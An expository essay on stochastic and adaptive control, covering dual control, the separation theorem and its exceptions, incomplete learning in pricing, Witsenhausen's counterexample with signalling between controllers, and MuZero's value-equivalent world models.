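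DTU Compute's course slides, *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), still give similar advice: cautious controllers suit constant or nearly constant parameters, but not time-varying systems in general. But constant parameters do not guarantee safety. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) uses a simplified model of helicopter vibration with unknown but fixed parameters.

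### Dual control

A better controller would accept a somewhat larger error now to do better later. Åström calls this dual control, following A. A. Feldbaum, who introduced the idea in the early 1960s. Feldbaum argued that a controller of an uncertain process has to both steer it and probe it.

Suppose the controller has two attempts at hitting the target of 1, with the same starting belief. On the last attempt there is nothing left to learn for, so the cautious input is best. The first attempt is different. For each possible input, the controller has to average over the outputs it might see, the beliefs those outputs would lead to, and the errors it would then expect. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this kind of calculation preposterior analysis. For five possible first inputs it gives:

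| First input | Expected error, first attempt | Variance afterwards | Expected error, second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.19 (cautious) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| 0.38 (about the best) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.28 |
| 5 (certainty-equivalent) | 25.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 25.21 |

The best first input is about twice the cautious one. The gain from probing is small when only one attempt follows, but it grows when the controller can use the knowledge for longer. Even if the controller could learn only from its first attempt, an input of 1 would do better than every smaller input in the table once three attempts followed.

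The backwards calculation for planning on beliefs works for any number of attempts, but it has to store the lowest achievable loss for every belief the controller might hold. With one unknown strength, a belief consists of a mean and a variance, so a table with 100 values of each has 10,000 entries. With two unknown parameters, a belief consists of two means, two variances and a covariance, and a table at the same resolution has ten billion entries. With ten parameters, a belief consists of 65 numbers. The computer has to search over inputs and average over outputs for every entry.

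Åström put the practical limit at one or perhaps two unknown parameters, and wrote that nonlinear stochastic control did not yet have any practical applications. Computers have improved since 1975, but the number of table entries still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as computationally intractable except in special cases, such as those with finitely many states.

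Engineers therefore use approximations. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) surveys many of them. One simple method, which Wittenmark describes in a later encyclopedia article, encourages probing by adding a term to the loss function that depends on both the next input and the quality of the parameter estimates. Other methods approximate the backwards calculation. Åström cites simulations of interception and soft landing in which such controllers clearly outperformed certainty-equivalent ones, but they needed 45 seconds of computing time on a mainframe.

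### A sensor that works better in some places

The second system has a known actuator, but its sensor is less accurate in some places than in others. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives the example. The state is a position $x$, and an input $u$ moves it by $u$ plus some noise. The sensor measures the position with noise variance $1 + x^2$, so it is most accurate at $x = 0$.

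The position starts out with mean 0 and variance 1, and the movement adds another 1, so the variance is 2 just before the reading, whatever the input. Corva then measures how much the reading will reduce the uncertainty. If the sensor's noise variance is $R$, the expected information is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{2}{R}\right).$$

Information is measured here in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. Staying at 0 gives $R = 1$ and 0.55 nats, which reduces the variance to 0.67. Moving to 2 gives $R = 5$ and only 0.17 nats, which reduces it to 1.43.

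These figures are approximate because Corva evaluates the noise at the predicted position, which may not be the true one. Averaging the noise variance over the belief gives $R = 3$ at 0 and $R = 7$ at 2, which changes the information to 0.26 and 0.13 nats. Staying still gives more information under both rules, but by a factor of two instead of three. Neither rule is exact, since the true belief after such a reading is no longer a bell curve.

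As with the museum robot Minerva, the planner's goal affects the evidence the estimator receives but not the rule the estimator applies to it. A planner whose target is 0 gets good readings while staying there, but one whose target is 2 gets poor readings unless it moves away from its target.

Corva's interest is in active inference, the theory of perception and action that Baltieri and Buckley favour. In this theory, a planner scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, which it tries to keep low:

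$$G = -(\text{expected information}) - (\text{expected log-preference for what it will observe}).$$

In a linear model with fixed Gaussian noise, the first term, which is supposed to make the agent curious, has no effect on the choice between plans. The expected information depends only on variances, and ordinary inputs change only the mean, so every plan has the same expected information. Corva cites a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that this holds for every planning horizon.

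The separation theorem also relies on the fact that inputs don't affect variances. When sensor noise depends on position, both curiosity and the dual effect return. Corva proves that, with a single sensor reading at each step, the information term differs between plans exactly when the planned variances do.

When a system takes two readings, rewarding it for information in general does not ensure that it will learn what a later planner needs. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 before the readings. In one place, the noise variances are 1 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second, and in another place they are swapped. Both places yield 0.55 nats, but the remaining variances are 0.5 and 0.67 in the first place and 0.67 and 0.5 in the second. A captain sailing along a reef needs to know the distance to the reef much more precisely than the distance travelled along it. If the first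 coordinate is the distance to the reef, the first place is better for the captain, but the information term is the same for both.

### The 1974 theorem and its repair

In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) tried to determine when a controller can ignore the effect of its actions on what it can know. Their theorem covers systems with known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and any kind of sensor, so it applies to Corva's sensor but not to the actuator of unknown strength. It states that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of the cost weights if and only if the error covariance, given everything observed, does not depend on past inputs.

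The "if" half extends the regulator argument. If no input can change the error term in future costs, the controller can ignore that term. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued the "only if" half by contradiction. Suppose certainty equivalence is optimal but the error term does depend on the input. Then the certainty-equivalent input must also minimise the error term. But that input changes with the weight that the cost function gives to control effort, and the error term does not, so the input cannot minimise the error term at every weight.

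Derpich and Yüksel noticed that this fails when the estimate is zero. The certainty-equivalent input is then zero however heavily inputs are penalized, and zero may also be the most informative input. In their counterexample, the sensor gives no information at the first step and only the sign of the state at the second. The initial state is centred on zero, so if the controller does nothing, the next state is equally likely to be positive or negative, which makes its sign as informative as possible.

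In the simplest numerical example, the state has variance 2 at the second step, and learning its sign reduces this to 0.73 on average. If the controller first pushes the state by 1.41, the sign is more predictable, so learning it reduces the variance only to 1.12. The input therefore affects what the controller will know, but applying no input is best for both controlling the state and learning about it.

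Certainty equivalence is still optimal when there is no dual effect, which is the half of the theorem that engineers rely on. Derpich and Yüksel also weaken this condition. Inputs may affect the estimation error, provided they don't do so within some set of policies that includes both the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state stays within certain limits and noisy outside them. Because the disturbances are bounded, a controller that keeps the state near zero never lets it reach those limits, so the dual effect never occurs.

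The weaker condition covers more systems, but it makes separation depend on the goal, because the optimal policy depends on the goal. A planner with a target outside the limits would have to deal with the noisy readings. An engineer who had tested the estimator only with the first controller would have no warning of this.

*Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) describes a less contrived case of separation despite a dual effect. An encoder observes the state and sends a limited number of bits to the controller. The controller could steer the state to where the code is most precise. But if the designer can choose both the encoder and the controller freely, the best combination uses a certainty-equivalent controller, which does not steer for this purpose. Such a controller may not be optimal if either part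 is restricted, for example to a few permitted inputs.

Even in the favourable case, the goal affects the knowledge. The controller needs only the best estimate, but the best encoder allocates its bits to minimise a weighted sum of squared estimation errors, and the weights come from the controller's cost function. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, in *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, studied a related design in which a scheduler decides when to transmit. They could restore certainty equivalence by removing past inputs from the scheduler's rule, but the scheduler was then no longer optimal.

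### When learning makes no difference to future costs

Wang and colleagues approached the question through the cost function, using the model $y = \theta u + e$. Inputs in this model always affect the variance, so the classical condition fails. The researchers asked whether the certainty-equivalent input could still be the best choice at a single planning step.

The planner at that step minimises the present cost plus the expected future cost, which is some function $J(m, P)$ of the next belief. An input that will cut the variance by $\eta$ also spreads the possible new means around the old one with variance $\eta$, because evidence strong enough to reduce uncertainty is also strong enough to move the estimate. Take $J = m^2 + \lambda P$. Its expected value after the input is

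$$m^2 + \eta + \lambda(P - \eta) = m^2 + \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\,\eta.$$

If $\lambda = 1$, the two effects cancel and $\eta$ disappears. The input still changes how much the controller will know, but not its expected future loss. The certainty-equivalent input is then optimal, provided that it also minimises the present loss. The controller does better by probing if $\lambda > 1$, and by avoiding information if $\lambda < 1$.

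Wang and colleagues show that, for smooth cost functions, this cancellation happens at every belief exactly when $J$ satisfies the heat equation,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}.$$

With a further condition on how $J$ behaves as uncertainty vanishes, this means that $J$ equals the future cost if the controller knew $\theta$ exactly, averaged over the belief. Not knowing $\theta$ therefore adds nothing to future cost.

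This condition is hard to meet. In one example, the ideal input is $\theta$ itself, and the present cost is the expected squared distance from it, $(u-m)^2 + P$. With two steps to go, the best achievable cost of the final step is $P$, which does not satisfy the heat equation. For $m = 1$ and $P = 1$, the best input is about 1.2, while the certainty-equivalent input is 1.

The result also does not cover the controller that aims at an output of 1, because the input of 5 is not even the best choice for the present step. Wang and colleagues found that a dual effect alone does not make certainty equivalence suboptimal, but a planner will usually have some use for better knowledge. They do not try to show that certainty equivalence can be optimal at every step of a real problem.

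### Sellers who stop learning

A controller that learns too slowly may still learn enough eventually, but some controllers never do. Economists call this failure *incomplete learning*, and the standard example is a shop that has to find the best price for a product.

Suppose average sales at price $p$ are $10 - p$, and the product costs nothing to make. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 per period. The seller knows that demand is a straight line but not its height or slope. Noisy early sales lead the seller to estimate demand as $6 - \tfrac{3}{7}p$. According to this estimate, the best price is 7, with average sales of 3. The seller charges 7 and sells 3 on average, because $10 - 7$ is also 3. The data match the estimate, so the seller keeps charging 7 and earns 21 per period instead of 25.

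The same problem arises at prices other than 7. At a price of 4 the seller sells 6, which fits the estimate $12 - 1.5p$, and 4 is the best price under that estimate. For every price, there is a wrong demand line that makes the price look optimal and matches the sales made at it. This is because a line has two unknowns, and sales at a single price determine only one combination of them.

Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that a certainty-equivalent seller's estimates have a positive probability of never approaching the truth. Their remedy is to forbid prices within a band around the average of past prices, and to shrink that band over time. The seller then always learns the best price eventually.

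Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, showed that even the best method of learning demand loses revenue in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ periods, whereas a stuck seller loses in proportion to $T$. If the seller already knows average sales at one existing price, the unavoidable loss grows only as the logarithm of $T$. Only the slope of demand is then unknown, and the problem becomes a version of the unknown actuator. The input is the departure from the existing price, so a seller who keeps that price learns nothing about the slope.

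The stuck seller's mistake is partly one of planning. A full Bayesian belief would still include uncertainty about the slope, however many sales the seller made at 7. The certainty-equivalent planner ignores that uncertainty. A planner that used it could account for the value of what the seller would learn by trying another price, though it might still reject the experiment as too expensive.

### Where simple methods lose little

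Despite these failures, certainty equivalence works well for linear systems with quadratic costs and unknown parameters, once the parameter estimates are roughly right. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence Is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the extra cost is proportional to the square of the estimation error when that error is small enough.

Small errors in estimating the effect of control do little harm in the scalar regulator, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ with an effort weight of 1. If a controller that observes the state perfectly overestimates the effect of its pushes by 10%, its loss rises by only 0.14%. An overestimate of 20% raises the loss by 0.54%, about four times as much. When errors matter this little, there is little reason to probe heavily. The estimate of 0.2 in the actuator example was far outside this range, since its standard deviation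 was five times its mean.

Small errors still have to shrink, but a regulator can get stuck much as the seller does. Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown. A controller that always applies $u_t = -Kx_t$ observes $x_{t+1} = (a - bK)x_t + w_t$. It can estimate $a - bK$ from these data, but not $a$ or $b$ separately. *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) studies the simple remedy of adding random noise to the certainty-equivalent inputs.

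They proved that the total extra cost then grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can make it grow more slowly in general. Full dual control could therefore reduce the extra cost only by a factor that grows slowly, if at all, with time. However, their method needs a controller that already keeps the system stable during learning.

Houska notes that separation also holds approximately for many nonlinear systems when the noise is small. But a controller cannot stabilise some nonlinear systems at all unless it accounts for how its actions affect later measurements.

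Industry adopted certainty equivalence well before these proofs existed. Åström describes *self-tuning regulators*, which keep re-estimating the system's parameters and use the latest estimates as if they were true. By 1975, engineers had used them on paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker's autopilot. The regulators don't deliberately probe the system. Åström explains that they can work even when their model of the noise is wrong, because errors in the estimates can cancel in the control law.

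Take a system that follows

$$y_{t+1} = 0.9\,y_t + u_t + e_{t+1} + 0.5\,e_t,$$

and a regulator whose model leaves out the last term. The best control law for keeping the output near zero is $u_t = -1.4\,y_t$, which leaves only the new noise $e_{t+1}$ in the output. If the engineer fixes the coefficient of $u_t$ at its true value of 1, and the regulator settles down with the loop stable, it finds this law. But it does so by estimating the coefficient of $y_t$ as 1.4, when the true value is 0.9.

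For this goal, the wrong model works as well as the right one. But a second planner might use the wrong model to predict what would happen if someone switched the regulator off. According to the model, any deviation would grow by 40% at each step, but in the real system it would soon start shrinking by 10% at each step.

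## Two controllers that do not share what they know

The controller in the linear regulator receives every reading and has a complete record of its own actions. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published an example that keeps that problem's linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise but divides the work between two controllers. The first observes the state exactly, but the cost function penalizes it for moving the state. The second can move the state without penalty, but it receives only a noisy reading and has no access to the first controller's reading. Witsenhausen showed that linear rules, which are optimal for the linear regulator, need not be optimal here. Nobody has found the exact optimum for the standard version of his problem.

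Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, write the problem in essentially this form:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2$$

The initial state $x_0$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise $v$ has variance 1. The first action $u_1$ can depend only on $x_0$, and the second action $u_2$ only on $y$. Together the controllers minimise

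$$k^2\,E(u_1^2) + E(x_2^2),$$

where $k$ sets the price of moving the state at the first stage. Since $u_2$ is free, the second controller should simply subtract its best estimate of $x_1$, the mean of its belief. All the difficulty lies in choosing the first controller's rule.

### A few well-spaced values

Researchers usually test their methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If the first controller does nothing, the second must estimate a widely spread state from a noisy reading, and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first controller cancels the state completely, the cost is $0.04 \times 25 = 1$.

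A linear rule multiplies $x_0$ by a fixed fraction. Lu and Li give the best linear cost as 0.96, hardly better than doing nothing. The fractions 0.958 and 0.042 both achieve it. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that such ties occur whenever $k\sigma = 1$ and $k$ is small. Linear rules do badly because they can only shrink the bell curve. The second controller's error hardly falls until the curve is about as narrow as the noise, and by then the first controller has incurred nearly all of the movement cost.

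Witsenhausen's alternative moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5. The second controller then needs only the sign, and a reading falls on the wrong side of zero only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations. Its best estimate of the state from a reading $y$ is $5\tanh(5y)$. The final error almost disappears, and the cost falls to 0.404.

With more levels, the first controller has to move the state less. In 2001, Lee, Lau and Ho found a rule with seven levels, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. Suppose that $x_0$ is 8. The first controller moves it to 6.5, for a penalty of $0.04 \times 1.5^2 = 0.09$. Suppose noise then makes the second controller read 7.4. It knows the levels, so it picks the nearest one, 6.5, and subtracts it, which makes the final state zero. Noise large enough to make it pick the wrong level occurs about once in a thousand readings. Putting the levels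 closer together would reduce movement but cause more mistakes.

The first action therefore both controls the system and informs another controller. Control theorists call this *signalling*, or implicit communication. It differs from probing by a single controller, which acts to inform its own later decisions.

| First controller's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
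| Cancel the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (fraction 0.958) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels, ±5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Seven sloped steps | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

*Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) lists a cost of 0.1673 for Lee, Lau and Ho's rule and obtains 0.1669 from the same seven levels. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) attributes the record low cost to a 2017 search algorithm that can jump between steps by copying the action used at a nearby state. The best known cost is therefore about 0.167, less than a fifth of the best linear cost.

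The steps in the best known rules slope slightly. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering, 2025) explains the slope as a compromise between two strategies. When the penalty on movement is small, the first controller can push each state exactly onto a level. When the penalty is large, it does better to shift all the states in an interval by the same amount, which leaves them as spread out as before.

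### How close anyone has come to the optimum

Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that stepped rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives an example with $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$, where the best linear rule has a cost of almost 1, while rounding the state to evenly spaced values 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089. Grover, Park and Sahai also proved that no rule can have a cost below 0.00032 in this case, so rounding is within a factor of three of the optimum. They found numerically that, across all values of $k$ and $\sigma$, the cost of such rules is at most eight times their lower bound.

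Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of the problem is *NP-complete*, which means an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. But Grover and colleagues note that the proof needs initial states and noise that are not Gaussian. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) states that such results have no implications for Witsenhausen's original problem. They do make it very unlikely that a usable general formula could give the best rules for every choice of distributions.

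*Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that Witsenhausen's example can, in principle, be approximated by finer and finer finite versions of the problem. The paper's theorems do not make those finite versions easy to solve.

Another approach is to look for *person-by-person optimal* pairs, in which neither controller can lower the cost by changing its own rule alone. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) derive two coupled integral equations for such pairs in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*. The optimum must be person-by-person optimal, but so are some much worse designs. When either controller's rule is linear, the other's best reply is also linear, so both of the linear designs with a cost of 0.96 are person-by-person optimal.

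Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that no closed-form solution for the optimum is known, even for two stages. A month earlier, Lu and Li had proved exactly when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most ½, they are optimal for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only when $k$ is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark's $k = 0.2$, so linear rules are not optimal for the benchmark.

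Lu and Li proved that below the threshold, no optimal first rule is "tame", a technical term that covers every rule with finitely many steps and every algebraic formula. Under an optimal rule, the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_0$ does not approach a limit as $x_0$ grows. The seven-step rule therefore cannot be exactly optimal, and neither can any refinement of it with finitely many steps. This may matter little in practice, because the theorem does not rule out tame rules that perform almost as well as an optimal one. Even the advantage over linear rules can be tiny. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 points below the threshold and found no improvement on the best linear rule at 67 of them.

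Their theorem also corrects part of the 2025 work. Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that linear rules are never optimal when the initial variance is ten times the noise variance, however heavily movement is penalized. Lu and Li's formula gives a threshold of about $k = 1.95$ for that case, above which linear rules are optimal. This makes sense because a very heavy penalty limits the first controller to slight movements. Among slight movements with the same average penalty, those proportional to the state reduce the final error most.

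### The assumption that failed

This problem differs from the linear regulator in its *information pattern*. The second controller's reading depends on the first controller's action, but the second controller has neither the first one's observation nor a record of its action, so it cannot form a belief without knowing the first controller's rule.

Suppose again that $\sigma = 5$ and the reading is 7.4. If $k = 2$, the first controller's best rule barely moves the state, and the second controller should believe that $x_1$ is about 7.1, give or take 1. If $k = 0.2$ and the first controller uses the seven levels, the second should be almost certain that $x_1$ is 6.5. The sensor, the noise, the initial distribution and the reading are the same in both cases, so what the second controller should believe differs only because the penalty on movement has changed.

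Sharing memory removes the problem. If the second controller also received $x_0$, the first could do nothing and the second could subtract $x_0$ exactly, for a total cost of zero. Giving the second controller an exact copy of the first controller's action would be nearly as good. The first could set $u_1 = -0.001\,x_0$, at an expected cost of one millionth, and the second could calculate $x_0$ from the copy. The Kalman filter also needs an exact copy of the actions taken.

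Ho and Chu proved more generally in 1972 that linear rules are optimal in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems if, whenever one controller's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew. Zhu and Başar point out that Witsenhausen's problem violates this condition, because the first controller's action affects what the second observes, but the second lacks some of the first's information.

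The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the cost function matters too. Lu and Li cite a 1987 result by Bansal and Başar that, with the same information pattern, linear rules remain optimal if the cost function contains no product of the two actions. It would contain no such product if the second controller had to estimate the original state $x_0$. In Witsenhausen's problem, the second controller has to estimate the state after the first has moved it, so the first can make that state easier to estimate.

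### Is the example representative?

John Doyle, who had shown that LQG regulators have no guaranteed margins, questioned the example's relevance after a symposium in 2009. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) describe his two objections and reply to them.

Doyle first asked why engineers would make controllers communicate through the state when they could install a channel between them. Rotkowitz and Lall had proved that linear rules are optimal if the channel is perfectly reliable, has unlimited capacity and delivers each message before the effects of the action arrive. Grover and Sahai answer that no real channel is perfect. Martins had shown that when the channel is noisy, stepped rules that ignore it can beat linear rules that use it. A linear rule uses the channel to send the leading digits of the state, which the second controller can already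 estimate from its own reading.

Doyle's other objection concerned the cost. Rotkowitz had found that linear rules are optimal for minimising the worst-case ratio of the cost to the size of the initial state and the noise. Grover and Sahai reply that this criterion allows for noise of any size, whereas engineers usually have a rough idea of how large the noise can be. Suppose it never exceeds $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The first controller can use levels 3.46 apart, and the second will never confuse them. No state has to move more than 1.73, so the cost is at most $3k^2$, which is 0.12 at $k = 0.2$, however widely the initial state varies. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the noise.

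The reply to the second objection is convincing wherever engineers can bound the noise. The first objection still has some force, because an imperfect channel can be good enough in practice, and two programs on one computer can exchange exact copies of their data.

### Modules with a common score

None of these papers is about AI systems, so what follows is an inference. An AI system might have one module that acts and another that estimates the result from a limited view, without the first module's inputs. If developers design or train both to improve one common score, Witsenhausen's example shows that the best design may use the first module's actions as a code. The second module's estimates would then be accurate only for that code, and the code would depend on the score. If developers replaced the first module or changed how heavily the score penalizes its actions, the estimates could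 become wrong even though the sensors and the laws of motion stayed the same.

Grading the second module only on accuracy would not prevent this, because Witsenhausen's second controller already minimises only its own squared error. The penalty for movement is not part of that error and affects the second controller's beliefs only through the first controller's rule.

Training may not find such a code. Developers who improved one module at a time could get stuck at the linear design, since neither module can improve on it alone. Longer chains add more places to get stuck. Zhu and Başar studied three controllers in a row, where the middle one must use the same action to read one message and send another. Even with linear signalling rules, they found a case with three local optima, and the best of the three changed abruptly at two values of the initial variance.

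The inference applies where capacity is limited or where developers withhold one module's information from another. It does not apply to modules that share exact copies of their inputs and actions, because they don't need a code.

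## MuZero, whose model is trained to serve its planner

In 2019, DeepMind introduced MuZero, a game-playing program it deliberately designed without a full separation between knowledge and planner. MuZero learns a world model and plans with it, but the model never has to predict what the next screen or board will look like. It is trained only to predict the numbers that the planner uses. The model and the planner share data and need not share code, but the goal still shapes what the model learns.

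### Three networks and a search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which is built from three neural networks. The encoder turns recent observations, such as the last few screens, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action and computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction network takes a hidden state and computes a *policy* (a probability for each action) and a *value* (the total future reward to expect, with later rewards counting for less). In Go, the value predicts who will win.

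Before each move, MuZero searches through imagined continuations. Starting from the current hidden state, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, $\pi$ is the policy network's probability for it and $c$ is a weight. The second term steers the search towards actions that the policy network gives a high probability and that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new point, the dynamics network computes the hidden state there, the prediction network estimates its value, and the search uses that value to update $Q$ along the path. MuZero does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari video games, then picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.

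For training, the program takes a stretch of a past game, encodes the first position and runs the dynamics network for five steps with the actions that it really took. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k)+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term compares the predicted reward $r^k$ with the real one. The second compares the predicted value $v^k$ with the game's result or, in Atari, with the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The third compares the predicted policy $p^k$ with how often the search tried each action. No term compares a hidden state with a screen, a board or the true state of the game.

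MuZero became slightly stronger at Go than its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules. In Atari, it beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 games. Its Go model still worked well in searches of up to ten seconds per move, although it was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

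A Kalman filter has the same standard of accuracy whatever the controller's goal. MuZero's model is instead trained only to predict the quantities its planner uses, which are reward, value and policy. Training pushes the model to predict these accurately, but it needs to represent the state of the environment only as far as that state affects them.

### Good enough for a chosen purpose

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what it means for such a model to be good enough. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which calculates what a state is worth from what the states after it are worth. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, the update is

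$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the model determines the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model is good enough for a planner if it is value equivalent to the real world for the policies and functions that the planner will use.

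Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door opens onto a room with red walls and the right door onto one with blue walls. Each door sticks one time in five, which leaves the robot in the hall. The exit is two moves from either room. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each room is then worth 0.9 and the hall 0.79.

For either door, the Bellman update is $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.79) = 0.79$. A value-equivalent model has to get the 20% chance of sticking right, because any other probability would change this number. But it can divide the remaining 80% between the two rooms in any way, swap the colours, or merge the rooms into a single state. The robot will reach the exit just as quickly with any of these models.

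Now the goal changes to "find the red room". The merged model contains no red room. With the swapped model, the planner picks the right-hand door and the robot ends up in the blue room. The robot's camera shows the colours as clearly as before, but the training did not reward the model for recording them correctly.

Designers still use value equivalence. *VPFlow* (2026) treats two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for the current goal, which is the rule that merges the two rooms. Whether a detail matters also depends on how someone describes the task. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that wall texture may not matter for navigating a maze but might matter for finding food and water.

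### More goals leave fewer acceptable models

Suppose the developers add a function that is 1 in the red room and 0 everywhere else. Its expected value is 0.8 after the left door and 0 after the right door. The model must now send the robot to the correct room each time a door opens, so only the true model is left for this step.

Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, and that the true model always stays in the set if the network can represent it. In a finite world with known rewards, only the true model remains once the policies include, for each action, one that always takes it, and the functions include as many linearly independent ones as there are states. Independence matters because a function that only doubles the value of the exit rules out no more models.

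*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent's values determine a unique world model. In a finite world without randomness, a single goal is enough for almost every possible reward function, because nearly all of them give every state a different value. A maze with one exit is an exception, since places at the same distance from the exit have the same value. In a finite world with randomness, having as many goals as states is generally enough, and fewer are needed if each action can lead to only a few states.

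Letcher and colleagues also tested agents that learn values without building an explicit world model. One agent controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and trained on only four target positions for its fingertip. From the agent's values, they extracted a model of the arm with a normalized error of 0.00012, although the values themselves had an error of 0.57. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal for new goals, including a target speed for the joints, which had never been part of the agent's rewards. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents need increasingly accurate world models to achieve more complex goals.

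Training on rewards can therefore produce knowledge that is useful for other goals, if the original goals are varied enough. But the arm was a small system without randomness, and its full state was visible. The extraction method also requires the states to be given, whereas MuZero learns its own.

### Why designers accept this

The main reason is that a model with limited capacity has to leave something out, and its training objective determines what. Suppose the maze model has room for only two hidden states. A model used to find the exit should separate the hall from the rooms, while one used to find the red room should separate that room from everything else. No model with two states can do both. A model trained to predict camera images would probably group places by whatever changed the most pixels.

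Schrittwieser and colleagues criticized earlier designs for predicting whole screens, which used most of the models' capacity on potentially irrelevant detail. They also objected to designing the representation, the model and the planner separately, because the system then cannot adapt its model to suit planning. For systems that cannot represent everything, this second objection is an argument against separating the model from the planner at all.

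Grimm and colleagues compared value equivalence with the standard method, maximum likelihood, which looks for the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. They proved that maximum likelihood can miss a model that is perfect for the planner, even when the network could represent it. In tests on three small tasks, value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had the least capacity. Each model had to serve only one task, so the tests did not measure how much specialising would hurt performance on other tasks.

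Even without a tight capacity limit, better predictions do not reliably lead to better control. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to expert runs tended to earn more reward, but this trend did not hold for data that covered more of the possible states.

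Lambert and colleagues then took one model of the cart and adjusted only its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood score improved slightly. A small error at one point in the planned run was enough to ruin the result. They call the general problem *objective mismatch*, because the model is trained to maximise accuracy while the controller tries to maximise reward. Giving more weight to data near the best route helped when data were scarce, but this requires knowing the best route in advance.

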